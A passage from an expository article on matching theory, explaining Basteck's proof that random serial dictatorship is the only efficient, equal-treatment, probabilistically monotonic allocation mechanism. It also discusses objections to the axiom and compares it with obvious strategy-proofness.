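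If there is no such discrepancy, i must get z in every discrepancy at these profiles. If she got something worse, she could move z to the top without removing the discrepancy. But whoever has z ranks it last, so the two would want to swap, and the assignment would be inefficient. Since i always gets z, we can fix her ranking at one for which a discrepancy exists and consider only the others.

**We repeat the step with the next object.** At one of the remaining profiles with a discrepancy, we take the last agent to choose an object other than z and call her object y. The other agents who have not been set aside move y to just above z. The agent with y either does the same or always gets y in the remaining discrepancies, in which case we set her aside too. Each round adds one object to the shared bottom of the rankings.

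After n − 1 rounds, all agents who have not been set aside have identical rankings. If a discrepancy remains at some profile, f must make one assignment more likely than RSD does and another less likely, because the probabilities of all assignments sum to 1 under each rule. Each agent we set aside gets the same object in both assignments, so the assignments differ only in how they distribute the other objects among agents with identical rankings. Equal treatment then makes the two assignments equally likely under f and equally likely under RSD, which is a contradiction. If we have set everyone aside, only one assignment can have a discrepancy, which is impossible because the probabilities sum to 1.

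Like the uniqueness proofs for three and four agents, this proof uses only equations, not the inequality in the swap conditions. But the earlier proofs had to derive an agent's total probability of receiving an object, and larger markets don't provide enough equations for this. Pairwise responsiveness provides an equation for each assignment separately, so the same argument works for every market size.

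### Why strategy-proofness is weaker in allocation

In Gibbard's voting model, where agents rank all outcomes without ties, strategy-proofness and probabilistic monotonicity are equivalent. Swapping two neighbouring outcomes in an agent's ranking can affect only their probabilities, and the one that moves up cannot become less likely. If an outcome rises in several rankings, we can break the change into such swaps, none of which makes it less likely.

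In an allocation problem, an agent is indifferent between assignments that give her the same object, so her report can affect which of them a strategy-proof mechanism selects.

The rival to RSD for four agents and two objects takes advantage of this freedom. When agents 1 and 2 prefer a and agents 3 and 4 prefer b, it gives a to agent 1 or 2 and b to agent 3 or 4. If agent 1 switches to b, three agents prefer b and the mechanism follows RSD. Her chance of getting nothing is 1/2 in both cases, but the assignments in which she gets nothing change:

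| Who gets a | Who gets b | Rival, agent 1 prefers a | Rival, agent 1 prefers b | RSD, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 4 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Agent 4 | Agent 3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Pairwise responsiveness would require all four probabilities to stay the same, since agent 1 gets neither a nor b in these assignments.

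The organiser cannot avoid the violation by choosing a different lottery with the same matrix. When agents 1, 3 and 4 prefer b, agent 2 gets nothing with probability 1/2, and two of the other three then get one object each. If the third switched to preferring a, the rival mechanism would never select that assignment, because it would give a to someone who prefers b. Pairwise responsiveness would therefore require the assignment to have probability zero before the switch too. The same is true whichever of the three gets nothing, so the probabilities of these assignments could not add up to 1/2. Basteck concludes more generally that some strategy-proof mechanisms violate monotonicity whatever lotteries the organiser uses to produce their matrices.

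By the theorem, any mechanism that improves on RSD while keeping efficiency, equal treatment of whole assignments and strategy-proofness must violate weak object-wise non-bossiness. The non-bossiness axiom that Ben Zaquen and Holzman tested is too weak to rule out such mechanisms in large markets. It applies only when an agent's entire lottery stays the same. Basteck's condition applies to each object separately, so it restricts what happens to the other agents even when an agent's report changes her own chances.

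### The symmetrisation theorems as a corollary

The characterisation gives a short proof of Bade's theorem that symmetrising any efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy deterministic mechanism yields RSD. For deterministic mechanisms, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together are equivalent to Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a draw of roles leads to assignment μ, and the agents' rankings then change so that no object moves above the one each agent receives in μ. By Maskin monotonicity, the same draw still leads to μ, so the proportion of draws that lead to μ cannot fall. The symmetrised mechanism therefore satisfies probabilistic monotonicity. It is also efficient and treats equals equally, so by the characterisation it is RSD.

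This argument covers the core from random endowments and the later extensions without describing how agents trade. It does not need Bade's series of small changes or a separate treatment of braids. It also shows that drawing roles at random preserves monotonicity but not group-strategy-proofness, although Maskin monotonicity and group-strategy-proofness are equivalent for deterministic mechanisms.

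The theorem and its corollary also hold when an object has several copies, such as places at the same school, and agents are indifferent between them. Basteck describes the theorem as the first characterisation of RSD for this case. Receiving nothing can be treated as an object with enough copies for everyone. The theorem holds whether all agents must rank this object last or may prefer it to some of the others. It therefore also applies in the setting where Erdil showed that a strategy-proof mechanism can dominate RSD.

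The proof needs one change when objects have copies. Several agents may have the object that the others move down, so the proof deals with each of them in turn. If one of them moves the object to the top of her ranking and still does not get it, other agents must have all the copies, and at least one of those agents ranks the object near the bottom and would swap.

### Equal treatment of matrices instead of whole assignments

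In an appendix, Basteck compares the two versions of equal treatment. If agents with the same ranking have the same chances at some profile, some lottery with the same matrix also satisfies the stronger condition. To construct it, the organiser draws an assignment from the original lottery and shuffles the objects at random within each group of agents who share a ranking. Nobody's chances change, because everyone in a group already had the same chances.

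Basteck concludes that the stronger condition is no more restrictive for anyone who distinguishes mechanisms only by their matrices. This is true at each profile separately, but the theorem also requires monotonicity, which connects different profiles. Shuffling changes the lottery at profiles where some agents share a ranking and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so it may make a monotonic mechanism non-monotonic. The appendix therefore does not show that the theorem holds with equal treatment of matrices.

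The weaker form of equal treatment is sometimes enough. Monotonicity implies strategy-proofness, so in markets where the three axioms already determine RSD, equal treatment of matrices determines every agent's chances. In larger markets, anonymous matrices are enough. Drawing the roles at random then leaves the matrices unchanged, preserves efficiency and monotonicity, and makes the lottery satisfy the stronger form of equal treatment. By the theorem, the resulting mechanism is RSD, so the original mechanism is welfare-equivalent to RSD.

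### Is the axiom reasonable?

Basteck defends the axiom by arguing that a mechanism should respond to what agents want. If an assignment becomes more attractive to some agents and less so to none, it would be odd to select it less often. The idea is easy to explain and, unlike strategy-proofness, does not depend on how agents might try to manipulate the mechanism.

But agents in this model care only about their own objects, while the axiom restricts the probabilities of whole assignments, which can change without affecting any agent's chances. Suppose a mechanism for three agents follows RSD except when everyone ranks the objects a, b, c, in which case it uses the three-assignment lottery from the first section. At every profile, each agent has the same chance of getting each object as under RSD. Yet the mechanism violates monotonicity, because the assignment that gives a, b and c to agents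 1, 2 and 3 respectively has probability 1/3 when the rankings are identical but 1/6 if agent 3 swaps a and b. Ben Zaquen and Holzman note that the axiom cannot be stated for mechanisms that specify only a matrix of each agent's chances.

An organiser still has some reason to care about the whole lottery, because the matrix alone does not guarantee that agents will have no reason to trade after the draw. Basteck and Ehlers cite a 2003 observation by Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez that a lottery over efficient assignments can have the same matrix as one that uses only inefficient assignments. But this is a reason to require an efficient lottery, which is a separate axiom.

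A more serious objection is that monotonicity can rule out improvements that every agent would welcome. In the example with four agents and two objects, when two agents prefer a and two prefer b, the rival gives everyone a better lottery than RSD by no longer giving both objects to agents with the same favourite. Monotonicity forbids this. When agent 1 creates the even split by switching from b to a, the assignment that gives a to agent 3 and b to agent 4 becomes no less attractive to anyone, since agent 1 gets nothing in it. Its probability therefore must not fall.

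One could defend the axiom by arguing that an agent should not be able to influence what others get without affecting her own chances. *Non-bossiness* (Thomson, 2014) discusses the interpretations economists have proposed for the deterministic version of this idea and raises doubts about them. But in the example, agent 1's switch does change her chances of a and b, and the axiom restricts only what happens when she gets neither. It is hard to see why fairness would require that restriction if removing it makes everyone better off.

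The axiom also prevents the lottery from depending on how strongly agents prefer one object to another. Basteck extends the theorem to mechanisms in which agents report utilities, and RSD is still the only one that satisfies the axioms, even when equal treatment is required only for agents who report the same utilities. If two utility profiles imply the same rankings, no object overtakes another when moving from one to the other, so monotonicity applies in both directions and the lotteries must be identical. A mechanism therefore violates the axiom if it gives a higher probability of b to agents who value it almost as much as a, even when the agents who lose that probability would accept the trade.

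### Comparison with obvious strategy-proofness

Probabilistic monotonicity and obvious strategy-proofness both strengthen strategy-proofness, but neither implies the other. Basteck gives an example with three agents and three objects in which agent 1 chooses first. Agent 2 chooses next if agent 1 ranks the two remaining objects in alphabetical order, and agent 3 chooses next otherwise. The mechanism can be run as an obviously strategy-proof game, because each agent who has a choice takes her favourite remaining object.

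This mechanism is not monotonic, however. If all three agents rank the objects a, b, c, they receive a, b and c respectively. If agent 1 then swaps b and c, agent 3 chooses second and takes b. The probability of the original assignment falls from 1 to 0, even though agent 1 still ranks a first and the other rankings have not changed. Conversely, top trading cycles with fixed endowments is monotonic but not obviously strategy-proof when there are at least three agents.

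The two characterisations therefore exclude different mechanisms before the efficiency and fairness axioms leave only RSD. Pycia and Troyan's theorem requires full symmetry between agents and a balanced market with one copy of each object. Basteck's theorem has none of these restrictions and requires equal treatment only for agents with the same ranking.
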